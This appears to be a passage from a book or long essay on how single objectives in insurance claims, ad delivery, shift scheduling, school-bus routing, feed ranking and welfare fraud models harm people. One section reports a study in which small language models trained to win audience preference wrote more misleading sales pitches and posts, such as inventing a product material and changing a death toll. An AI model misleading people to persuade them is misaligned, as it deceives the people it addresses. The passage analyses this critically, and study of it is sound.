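Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments with the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each one. The list is a fixed rule and is not trained on data. When a bill arrives for a treatment that does not match the patient's diagnosis code, the system marks it for refusal and a doctor employed by Cigna signs off. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that these doctors had refused over 300,000 bills in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, whereas spending five minutes on each bill would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

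The earlier rule for fraud investigations, *pA* > *c*, explains why speed matters so much. An ordinary refusal could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars in staff time, so paying a small bill was often cheaper. PxDx removed most of this cost, *c*. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 bills a year that it had previously paid, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 a bill. Reviewing each bill individually would have cost more than that. Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that patients might pay more themselves and have "a negative customer experience", but it still added the test.

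Cigna's PxDx system did not make refusals any easier for patients to contest, and Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against one. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal because he had no previous record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it was justified, and Cigna paid.

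Cigna disputes much of this account. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' positions in a California lawsuit. In it, Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for covered services, that doctors make the decisions using evidence-based policies, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. Cigna also stresses that the patient has already had the treatment, so a refusal affects only who pays. That makes PxDx less dangerous than refusing to cover a nursing facility for someone leaving hospital, but a patient who has received one unexpected bill may hesitate before having the next test.

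The plaintiffs' case is weaker in some respects than the headlines suggested. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), the judge found no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs' bills had never gone through PxDx. He also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. But he allowed some of the plaintiffs to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to members and broken a California law that lets only licensed clinicians refuse care as medically unnecessary. He assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as judges must at that stage, and reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case cannot oversee an algorithm.

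By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed to argue whether the case can be a class action between October 2026 and March 2027, so a ruling on PxDx itself is at least several months away.

### How to read a 95% success rate

Critics often cite successful appeals as proof that insurers' decisions are wrong. The complaint against UnitedHealth, for example, treats a reversal rate above 90% as nH Predict's error rate. The best recent figures come from HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, which examined the decisions of 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term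 Acute Care* covers the other two facility types in the table. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Facility | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversed, per 1,000 refusals | Never appealed, per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 171 | 820 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 133 | 690 |
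| Long-term acute care | 65% | 36% | 36% | 130 | 640 |

Out of every 1,000 refusals to cover nursing facility care, 820 were not appealed. If every reversal on appeal corrected a mistake, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if all 820 were correct, to 99%, if all 820 were mistaken. The appeals cannot narrow this range because people choose whether to appeal, which is another case of the selective labels problem. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but so may those with a determined relative to help them.

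A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake. The patient's doctor may have sent new information. KFF suggests that insurers may also give in to keep a case from an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would lower the plan's public star rating.

The 95% reversal rate still matters because insurers almost never stand by a refusal of a nursing facility when somebody appeals. Either reviewers often decide without information that they could have requested, or they issue refusals that the insurer is unwilling to defend. KFF reports that a first refusal delays care by five to six days on average. Many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing facilities and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals.

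Estimating how many refusals are wrong requires checking a sample that includes the ones nobody appealed. The inspector general did this in an earlier study, described in the Senate report, and found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests it examined from 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 95%, but it would still amount to almost 85,000 wrongly refused requests a year. The study covered many kinds of care and came before the sharp rise in UnitedHealthcare's refusals, so the rate for nursing facilities today could be considerably higher.

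Low appeal rates also protect the savings. Let *S* be the amount an insurer saves when a refusal stands, *a* the share of refusals that people appeal, and *r* the share of appeals that succeed. Ignoring staff costs, the average saving per refusal is

(1 − *ar*)*S*

For nursing facilities, 18% of denials are appealed and 95% of those appeals succeed, so the insurer keeps 83% of the savings. If every denial were appealed with the same success rate, it would keep 5%. Cigna expected 5% of PxDx denials to be appealed, so it would keep at least 95% of the savings even if every appeal succeeded.

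In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify refusals that patients were likely to appeal. The stated aim was to make the correct decision early, which would benefit patients who would otherwise have had to appeal. But the subcommittee points out that this would target refusals likely to be appealed, rather than wrongful refusals in general. It would not help patients who were too ill or confused to appeal.

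### Paying reviewers from the savings

Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorisation, but in January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Under the terms Medicare announced in 2025, technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments, including skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent.

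A hypothetical vendor that receives 10% of savings earns $500 by stopping a $5,000 procedure and nothing by approving it, whether the procedure was useless or badly needed. The Florida psychiatrists Kerr describes had a milder version of this incentive, because they were still paid something for finding a person competent.

Medicare excluded emergency care from the pilot and added other safeguards: a licensed clinician must make every decision to refuse, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the vendor's pay also depends on measures of quality. The most useful protection may be the choice of treatments, which Medicare limited to ones it considers prone to waste or fraud. As with the fraud models, a higher base rate of waste or fraud means fewer mistaken refusals for a reviewer of given skill. Resubmission, however, helps only patients whose doctors persist, and the quality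 measures will offset the incentive to refuse care only if they capture wrongful refusals that nobody contests. A fall in spending cannot show whether the pilot works, because wrongful refusals also reduce spending.

### When refusing care is right

Insurers have a serious case for limiting some care. Doctors and facilities often earn more by doing more, and unnecessary procedures or needlessly long stays can harm patients as well as waste money. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that it blocked care Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and that everyone gains when costs fall. Some studies cited in the Senate report found that Medicare Advantage members used less care after leaving hospital than people in traditional Medicare and did just as well or better, for example with fewer readmissions. Those studies mostly used data from 2018 or earlier, before the recent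 rise in refusals. Insurers also already have a financial reason to prevent readmissions, so fewer readmissions are only weak evidence about patients' mobility or the burden on their families.

Savings can also reach members, because insurers submit a bid to Medicare each year and a lower bid can mean lower premiums or better benefits. In April 2021 CVS managers looked for $19.5 million in Medicare savings, apparently for this bid. One idea was an AI system for monitoring patients in nursing facilities, which CVS later expected to save $77.3 million over three years. The documents do not show how much of the money members would have received.

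Independent clinicians could test the argument about waste by reviewing a random sample of refusals without knowing which had been appealed. Refusal rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23% across insurers, so researchers could also compare similar patients of different insurers and record who died, who could walk and how much care relatives provided. A better test would be for an insurer to approve a random selection of borderline requests and review the rest as usual. If both groups recovered equally well, the refusals in the second group would mostly have removed waste. Testing the argument about premiums would require auditors to trace the savings through insurers' bids.

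Medicare does not yet regularly collect even basic data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved, although the inspector general has recommended that it do so. It began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detailed data by plan and service, and expects to make this reporting compulsory from 2027. KFF expects that those data will not be available for several years.

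## Cost and engagement as objectives in advertising, staffing, transport and social feeds

Companies and public bodies also use single objectives to target job adverts, draw up shifts, plan bus routes and rank posts. These systems don't accuse or refuse anyone, so the people who lose out have little reason to complain to whoever chose the objective. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay gets a letter and can appeal, but a woman who is never shown a job advert isn't notified, and she and the employer may never learn that an algorithm showed it to someone who cost less to reach.

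### The price of showing an advert to a woman

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) studied how online platforms delivered an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. The advert ran on Facebook in 191 countries, with settings that allowed men and women to see it equally. About 20% more men than women saw it, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian business research centre.

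The reason is how platforms sell advertising space. An advertiser supplies an advert, a description of who may see it, a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Whenever one of those people opens a page with room for an advert, the platform holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person, and usually bids on their behalf.

Suppose Anna and Ben are both eligible to see the careers advert. A clothing company will pay up to 3 cents to show Anna its own advert, but only 2 cents to show it to Ben. The careers advertiser has to match those prices, so $30 buys 1,000 views by people like Anna or 1,500 by people like Ben. If 1% of each group click, each click costs $3 from Anna's group and $2 from Ben's. An algorithm that buys the cheapest clicks will spend the money on Ben's group for as long as it can. If 1.2% of Anna's group clicked, each of their clicks would still cost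 $2.50. Their click rate would have to reach 1.5% to bring the cost down to $2.

A clothing company bids more to reach a woman because she is more likely to buy its clothes, and this crowds out the science careers advert even though the company has no view about women in science. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker said the same thing would happen to adverts for housing, insurance or banking jobs, because women make more household purchases and so cost more to reach. Lambrecht and Tucker found the same pattern on other large platforms.

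Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in *Discrimination through optimization* by running identical adverts on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. If women cost more to reach, an advertiser with a small budget should lose more of the auctions for them. The audiences were over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. A small charity could therefore reach a different audience from a rich company with the same advert and settings. Ali and colleagues also point out that women had clicked on the careers advert more often than men, so lack of interest cannot explain why fewer of them saw it.

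### Predicting who will click

Facebook told advertisers that the winner of its ad auction was the advert with the highest "total value", which combined the bid with predictions of how people would respond and how relevant they would find the advert. Suppose a forestry company offers $2 for a click on a job advert, and the platform predicts that Ben has a 1.1% chance of clicking and Anna a 0.9% chance. The advert is worth 2.2 cents when shown to Ben and 1.8 cents when shown to Anna. If a rival advert is worth 2 cents for either of them, Ben sees the job and Anna doesn't, because of a difference of 0.2 percentage points in their predicted click rates. Real auctions have many rivals whose bids vary, so such differences usually skew the audience rather than exclude a group completely.

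To measure the skew, Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, changing the content but keeping the budget and eligible audience the same. The audience for an advert about bodybuilding was more than 75% male, while the audience for one about cosmetics was more than 90% female. The picture accounted for most of the difference. When the researchers swapped the two pictures halfway through a run, the audiences reversed within about an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

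This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself, before it had data on how people responded. The researchers tested this by making photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. The invisible pictures skewed the audience about as much as the visible ones. When all American adults were eligible to see them, adverts with stereotypically masculine pictures reached audiences that were 58% male, compared with 44% for adverts with stereotypically feminine pictures.

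The skew also appeared in adverts for real jobs. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters in which everyone from a given region was of the same race, then inferred race from region. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black. All the adverts ran at the same time with the same settings, so competition from other advertisers cannot explain the differences. Ali and colleagues caution that these figures describe their own adverts, not job adverts in general.

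Matching adverts to people's tastes is often harmless. The researchers also advertised lists of the year's best albums. The country list reached an audience that was 80% white, and the hip-hop list one that was 13% white. But a click counts the same whether it leads to an album or a job, so the objective doesn't include the value of hearing about work that people like you seldom do.

Regulators first addressed how advertisers targeted their adverts. In 2019 the US housing department sued Facebook for enabling discrimination, and Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" about its delivery system. To settle several other lawsuits, the company stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postal code. This change would not have affected Ali and colleagues' results, because their adverts were already open to both men and women. The restrictions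 could also make a skew harder to correct, since an employer who notices that few women see an advert can no longer pay for a second campaign aimed at women. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to change delivery in a settlement with the US Justice Department. It would build a system to bring the mix of sex and estimated race among people who see a housing advert closer to the mix among those eligible to see it.

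### Shifts that follow the forecast

Employers face a similar choice between cutting this week's costs and meeting their long-term goals. A shop can use software that forecasts how many customers will come each hour, calculates how many staff are needed, and finds the cheapest shifts to cover that need. If the shop is forecast to need two assistants in the morning and five in the afternoon, short shifts that change with the forecast cost less than regular ones.

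An assistant on $15 an hour might then work 30 hours one week and 12 the next, earning $450 and then $180. The rent stays the same, and the changing hours make it hard to arrange childcare or a second job. None of this adds to the shop's wage bill, so an objective of minimising wages gives it no weight. A manager scheduling by hand on a tight wage budget can produce the same timetable.

Susan Lambert, who studies low-paid work at the University of Chicago, says retail hours often fluctuate from day to day as well as from week to week (Bauld, 2018). She and other researchers ran a randomised trial with the clothing chain Gap to find out what steadier hours would cost. Twenty-eight stores in San Francisco and Chicago took part, and 19 of them changed how they scheduled staff, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’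 productivity*. The changes included fixed start and end times for shifts, the same shifts for each person from week to week, and a core team of part-timers.

Bauld reports that median sales in the stores rose by 7% and labour productivity by 5%. A later analysis by Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) found that productivity rose by 5.1%, because sales were 3.3% higher and the stores used 1.8% less labour. In a store that sells $100,000 of clothes a week with 1,000 hours of work, that would mean selling $103,300 with 982 hours, or about $105 an hour instead of $100. Staff worked harder and arrived late less often.

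The 1.8% is the more surprising result, because unstable shifts are supposed to save on wages even if they lose some sales. In this trial, the steadier schedules saved labour as well as increasing sales, so the usual practice was worse for the workers and did not reduce labour costs.

The trial covered only 28 stores of one chain, which had commissioned it, and only nine of the stores served as controls. It also changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most, or how much of the original problem came from software rather than managers. Still, random assignment makes it much better evidence than a comparison between companies that happen to treat their staff differently.

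Gap took in nearly $3 million of extra revenue but had not committed to stable scheduling when the study's results came out, according to HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*. In an article excerpted in MR Magazine's *Research*, the researchers write that study after study had found shops understaffed at peak hours, and that retailers had ignored the findings. One likely reason is that a shop's accounts show the wages it saves but not the sales it loses when customers give up and leave. Suppose another assistant on a busy Saturday costs $15 an hour and sells $60 more of clothes, of which $24 is profit before wages. The shop would gain $9 by paying for the extra hour, but if it doesn't, its accounts show only the $15 saving.

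### The Louisville school buses

When a school district is short of bus drivers, children may not get to school. Jefferson County Public Schools, which covers Louisville and is the largest district in Kentucky, ran 770 bus routes in 2021–22 and could not find enough drivers. It hired AlphaRoute to redesign its routes and school start times with an optimiser, software that searches for the plan that does best on a stated objective within stated limits. The final plan needed 567 buses.

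The Associated Press (2023) reported that some children were on buses until just before 10 p.m. on 9 August 2023, the first day of term. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) report that the district cancelled more than a week of classes and that AlphaRoute had similar problems in two Ohio cities the year before.

Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit commissioned by the district, reproduces the form district staff used to tell AlphaRoute what they wanted. Under "primary objective", staff wrote that they wanted to increase efficiency to improve students' experience, with later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note in reply began "reduce bus count" and kept a version of the later starts, but did not mention crowding or ride length.

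The same form set the optimiser's limits. District staff seem to have guessed several of them, since they put question marks after their answers, and AlphaRoute then changed the figures in its notes.

| Limit | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each student getting on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
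| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes, already extended because of the shortage | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

(Magnet schools offer special programmes and draw students from a wide area.) Each change made it easier to find a plan with fewer buses, but harder to drive that plan on time. A bus that picks up 45 students at 15 stops would stand still for 22.5 minutes on the district's figures and a little over 11 on AlphaRoute's. If the district's estimate was right, a bus scheduled on AlphaRoute's figures would fall 11 minutes behind on its first run. Most buses made three runs in a morning, so by the third it could be more than half an hour late.

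The satellite tracking records from 9 August fit this pattern. Buses were late for 45% of recorded arrivals at schools that started at 7:40, 74% at those that started at 8:40 and 82% at those that started at 9:40. The district had not set up the tracking properly, so some of the late arrivals may be errors, but Prismatic Services thinks it unlikely that all of them are. In the afternoon, 16% of buses reached a school more than 45 minutes after lessons had ended.

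AlphaRoute disputes who was responsible for the limits. In WHAS11's *Auditing company blames JCPS and AlphaRoute for August bus fiasco*, it said that most of the problems came from the district's direct guidance, approvals or deadlines. That may well be true. The audit shows that the figures changed but not who proposed each change, and a district desperate for a plan with fewer drivers had its own reasons to accept optimistic figures.

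The optimiser also lacked information. The district gave AlphaRoute a list of students entitled to a bus, but not the number who rode one, because it did not regularly count riders across its schools. One leader said the district relied on "gut feeling". AlphaRoute asked for ridership data only in June 2023, after the district had fixed the new start times. AlphaRoute's data form also had no question about how much longer a student in a wheelchair needs to board. The auditors found that the plan left out most of the stops for two schools, about 1,500 students who had permission to stay at their old schools, and many daycare centres. Some stops required children to cross wide roads without a crossing.

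Actual ridership matters because a bus assigned 60 students may carry only 35. Anne Arundel County in Maryland has slightly more eligible students than Louisville and a larger area, but it counted its riders, assigned more students to a bus than it could seat, and managed with 519 buses. The auditors warn that the two districts are not completely comparable. Even so, better ridership data might have saved Louisville as many buses as the tighter time limits did, without the delays.

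The number of buses was also a poor guide to cost. AlphaRoute let a bus follow entirely different routes in the morning and afternoon, and expected this to reduce the number of buses and the distance they drove. But the fleet drove 45% further in December 2023 than in December 2022, over the same number of school days. Students who kept their old schools account for some of the increase, but Prismatic Services thinks the new route design was probably a bigger factor.

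The district's superintendent, Marty Pollio, gave a different explanation at the time, telling Education Week (2023) that officials had added stops after AlphaRoute drew up the plan and had not allowed for the extra time. AlphaRoute counted 5,000 added stops. The auditors replied that staff had to add many of them to repair the plan, and their estimates of the necessary repairs total almost exactly 5,000. AlphaRoute rejects this too. According to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024), the company denies that it overlooked the two schools and accuses Prismatic Services, which also advises districts on bus routes, of a conflict of interest. The auditors deny the conflict. On either account, the timetable no longer matched the routes the buses had to run.

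People in the district could have caught this. In January 2023 AlphaRoute told the district's managers that a plan with about 570 buses would mean longer walks and longer rides. It sent them charts of the number of buses in use, but no figures for how many children would walk or ride further. The managers mostly kept the transport department out of the planning. Its coordinators did not see the routes until mid-July, and then worked 35 days in a row to fix them. A few days before term, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. According to Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout* (2024), some staff said managers ignored their warnings. Boston had dropped an optimised plan for its school start times before it took effect, but Louisville introduced new routes, new start times and a new school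 choice system on the same day.

Minimising the number of buses had a serious purpose. A plan that needs more drivers than a district employs will also strand children, and using fewer buses was the only way to avoid that without hiring. After the failure, the district proposed ending transport for most magnet students, which the auditors called inequitable. James Craig, a board member, supported the cut, arguing that it would be negligent to run more routes than there were drivers. The driver shortage was going to hurt someone, and the optimiser's low bus count had hidden the need to decide who that would be.

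The district paid AlphaRoute $858,167 in total, according to local television station WDRB. The district has since set up its own routing team and chosen different software, which it planned to use across the district from the 2026–27 school year.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media platforms choose which posts to show first by predicting engagement, meaning what a user will do in response to a post. Engagement can be high even when users dislike some of what they are shown. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement for each post, including whether the user would reply, share it or stay on it for at least two minutes.

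Someone has to decide how much each kind of response counts towards a post's score. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of getting a like from you and almost no chance of a reply, while an insulting post about a politician has a 4% chance of a like and a 4% chance of an angry reply. If a reply counts as much as ten likes, the photo scores 0.10 and the insulting post scores 0.44, so you see the insulting post first. The score is the same whether you reply because you enjoyed the post or because it upset you.

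Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about every post, in random order, without being told which set it came from.

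The second set also reflected whom people had chosen to follow, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ranking. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much posts vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What users reported | Twitter's ranking compared with most recent posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
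| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see posts like this (political posts) | −0.18 |

Twitter's engagement-based ranking made readers both angrier and happier. Users wanted the posts it chose slightly more than the most recent ones, but for political posts they preferred the most recent. In terms of Goodhart's law, engagement was a weak proxy for what users said they wanted overall and a misleading one for political posts.

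One reply is that people's behaviour is better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. Someone may tell a researcher that they would like more civil debate and then spend the evening reading insults. Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. On this view, a platform that relied on surveys and ignored clicks would show people what they think they ought to choose instead of what they actually choose.

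The reply is partly persuasive, and the small positive result for all posts supports it. But people can spend time on something without being glad they did, as drivers do when they slow down to look at a crash. Users in the study had little reason to be embarrassed about saying in an online survey that they wanted the angry political posts, but on average they wanted them less than the posts they would have seen anyway.

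Asking users directly has its own drawback, because it can narrow the range of political views they see. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The new list had less anger and hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Even a ranking that perfectly satisfied each reader would not take account of the people whom the posts insult. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, the list had far fewer attacks and did not narrow people's reading in this way.

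These results come from a single point in time. The users were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and half of the posts available for re-ranking had come from the engagement algorithm. It is also unclear whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on political hostility. However, those experiments could not detect whether people learn to write angrier posts because such posts spread, which is a likely effect of engagement ranking.

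### Language models trained on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win over an audience in three simulated settings. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, playing 20 people with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winners. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. After training, a separate model checked new messages against the original facts.

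The next table gives the results of the second version. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of contests against its untrained self.

| Setting and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
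| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger and more consistent than these results. It pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 points raised misleading pitches by only 5.7%. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is the rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in the last row. That increase is real, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check.

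A small increase in misleading pitches can matter to a large seller. The trained Llama model's rate of misleading sales pitches was 0.32 percentage points higher, which would mean 3,200 more of them per million. The seller would see the higher sales straight away but would learn about the misleading pitches only if customers complained.

El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over from the simulation. The study did not test whether the false claims were what persuaded people. In the table's social media row, the Llama model won more contests after training and misled less often, which suggests that persuasion need not depend on false claims. The audience there apparently happened to reward something other than made-up claims, and training would have adapted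 the model to whatever the audience rewarded.

The models were far smaller than the leading ones of 2026 and wrote single messages instead of running a business, so these rates are weak evidence of what a current system would do if a company told it to maximise profit. But the training method requires only a record of which messages worked, which any company that tests its adverts already has.

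## Adding the missing values to the objective

The simplest way to repair a harmful objective is to find a better label in existing records. Researchers did this when they predicted illness instead of medical costs, and when they counted all unpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits. But a benefits office may want to recover money and also leave honest people alone, and no single label records both. It can then use multi-objective optimisation, which means choosing by several quantities and stating the trade-off between them.

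### A price, a limit or a list of options

Suppose the office has four policies for choosing whom to investigate. The last three columns show each policy's value if the office subtracts a penalty for every innocent person it investigates.

| Policy | Money recovered | Innocent people investigated | Worth at £20 a person | Worth at £100 a person | Worth at £400 a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
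| A | £100,000 | 500 | £90,000 | £50,000 | −£100,000 |
| B | £90,000 | 200 | £86,000 | £70,000 | £10,000 |
| C | £75,000 | 150 | £72,000 | £60,000 | £15,000 |
| D | £80,000 | 180 | £76,400 | £62,000 | £8,000 |

The price corresponds to the burden *h* in the earlier fraud formula. A brings in £10,000 more than B but burdens 300 more innocent people, or about £33 each, so A is best only if the price is below £33. B brings in £15,000 more than C but burdens another 50 people, or £300 each. B is therefore best between £33 and £300, and C is best between £300 and £500. At £500 the harm done by C equals the money it recovers, so above that price the office should investigate nobody.

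D is never the best choice, whatever price is put on a needless investigation, although it recovers more than C and troubles fewer people than B. An office that prefers D to C accepts 30 more needless investigations to recover another £5,000, so it must price each at no more than £167. If it also prefers D to B, it gives up £10,000 to avoid 20 needless investigations, so it must price each at £500 or more. No price satisfies both conditions.

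A limit can lead the office to choose D. If it may investigate at most 180 innocent people, it can't choose A or B, and D recovers more than C. D makes sense only if the office has to stick to one policy, because following B for 60% of the year and C for the rest would also mean investigating 180 innocent people but would recover £84,000. A limit is easy to explain and to check, but under it, investigating the 180th innocent person doesn't count against a policy at all, while investigating the 181st is unacceptable whatever the gain. It also gives the office no reason to investigate fewer than 180.

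The office could instead publish the whole table and let elected politicians choose. All four policies are on what economists call the trade-off curve, because none of them recovers more money than another while troubling fewer people. A fifth policy that recovered £70,000 and troubled 190 people would not be on it, because C recovers more and troubles fewer.

The table gives no basis for deciding whether a needless investigation should count as £30 or £300. An economist might ask how much people would pay to avoid one, but someone with little money would offer less to avoid the same distress, so this method would put a lower price on poor people's burdens. Setting the price is a moral and political choice, and the result depends on who makes that choice.

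Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose between a slower decision on benefits by a human and a faster one by AI with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful refusal. People on benefits were less willing than others to accept the extra errors. Those not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The choices were hypothetical and concerned refusals rather than investigations, but they suggest that a weight for errors based on average public opinion would be lower than the one claimants would choose.

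### Software that learns many trade-offs at once

A table can compare four policies, but a real system may have thousands. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) tested a way to find policies automatically using reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error with a score called a reward. Their method trains one model that can follow many policies, and the user chooses the balance of results it aims for. It looks for every policy that no other policy beats on every measure, so it can find options like D.

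The researchers tested this approach on simulated credit card payments. For each payment, the software decided whether to ask the customer for extra proof of identity. It gained a point when a genuine payment went through and lost one when it missed a fraud or the customer gave up. The researchers also measured how equally it treated customers from two continents with different fraud rates, and whether it treated similar payments alike.

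When the software was trained only to earn points, policies with nearly the same number of points differed widely on two measures of fairness between the continents. One compared the share of frauds caught, and the other compared the share of challenged payments that were fraudulent. A company might therefore be able to choose a fairer policy while losing few points. But when the software was trained to balance its aims, the policies that put the most weight on points did worse on the second measure. No policy did well at treating similar payments alike, whatever it was trained for. In a separate simulation of hiring, the software treated men and women almost equally with a small loss in the quality of the team.

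The researchers raised the fraud rate in the simulation to about 10%, much higher than in real payments, so that the software would have enough cases. The user also has to choose the fairness measures before training starts, and different measures produce different lists of options. The researchers did not test whether officials or customers could make a sensible choice from such a list.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

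Amsterdam tried to build fairness into a welfare fraud model. A caseworker in the city's welfare office reviews each new application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites a city official's figures showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, without bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

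The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its features so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that might stand in for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

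The city also consulted a council of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. Their comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but the council opposed the whole project. In March 2022 the council wrote that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end, but the city continued it.

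Amsterdam then had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several possible measures of fairness for the first version of the model. A "wrongly flagged" application here is one that did not need further investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
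| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance that a blameless applicant was flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model seems unfair to non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and to Dutch applicants on the second. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

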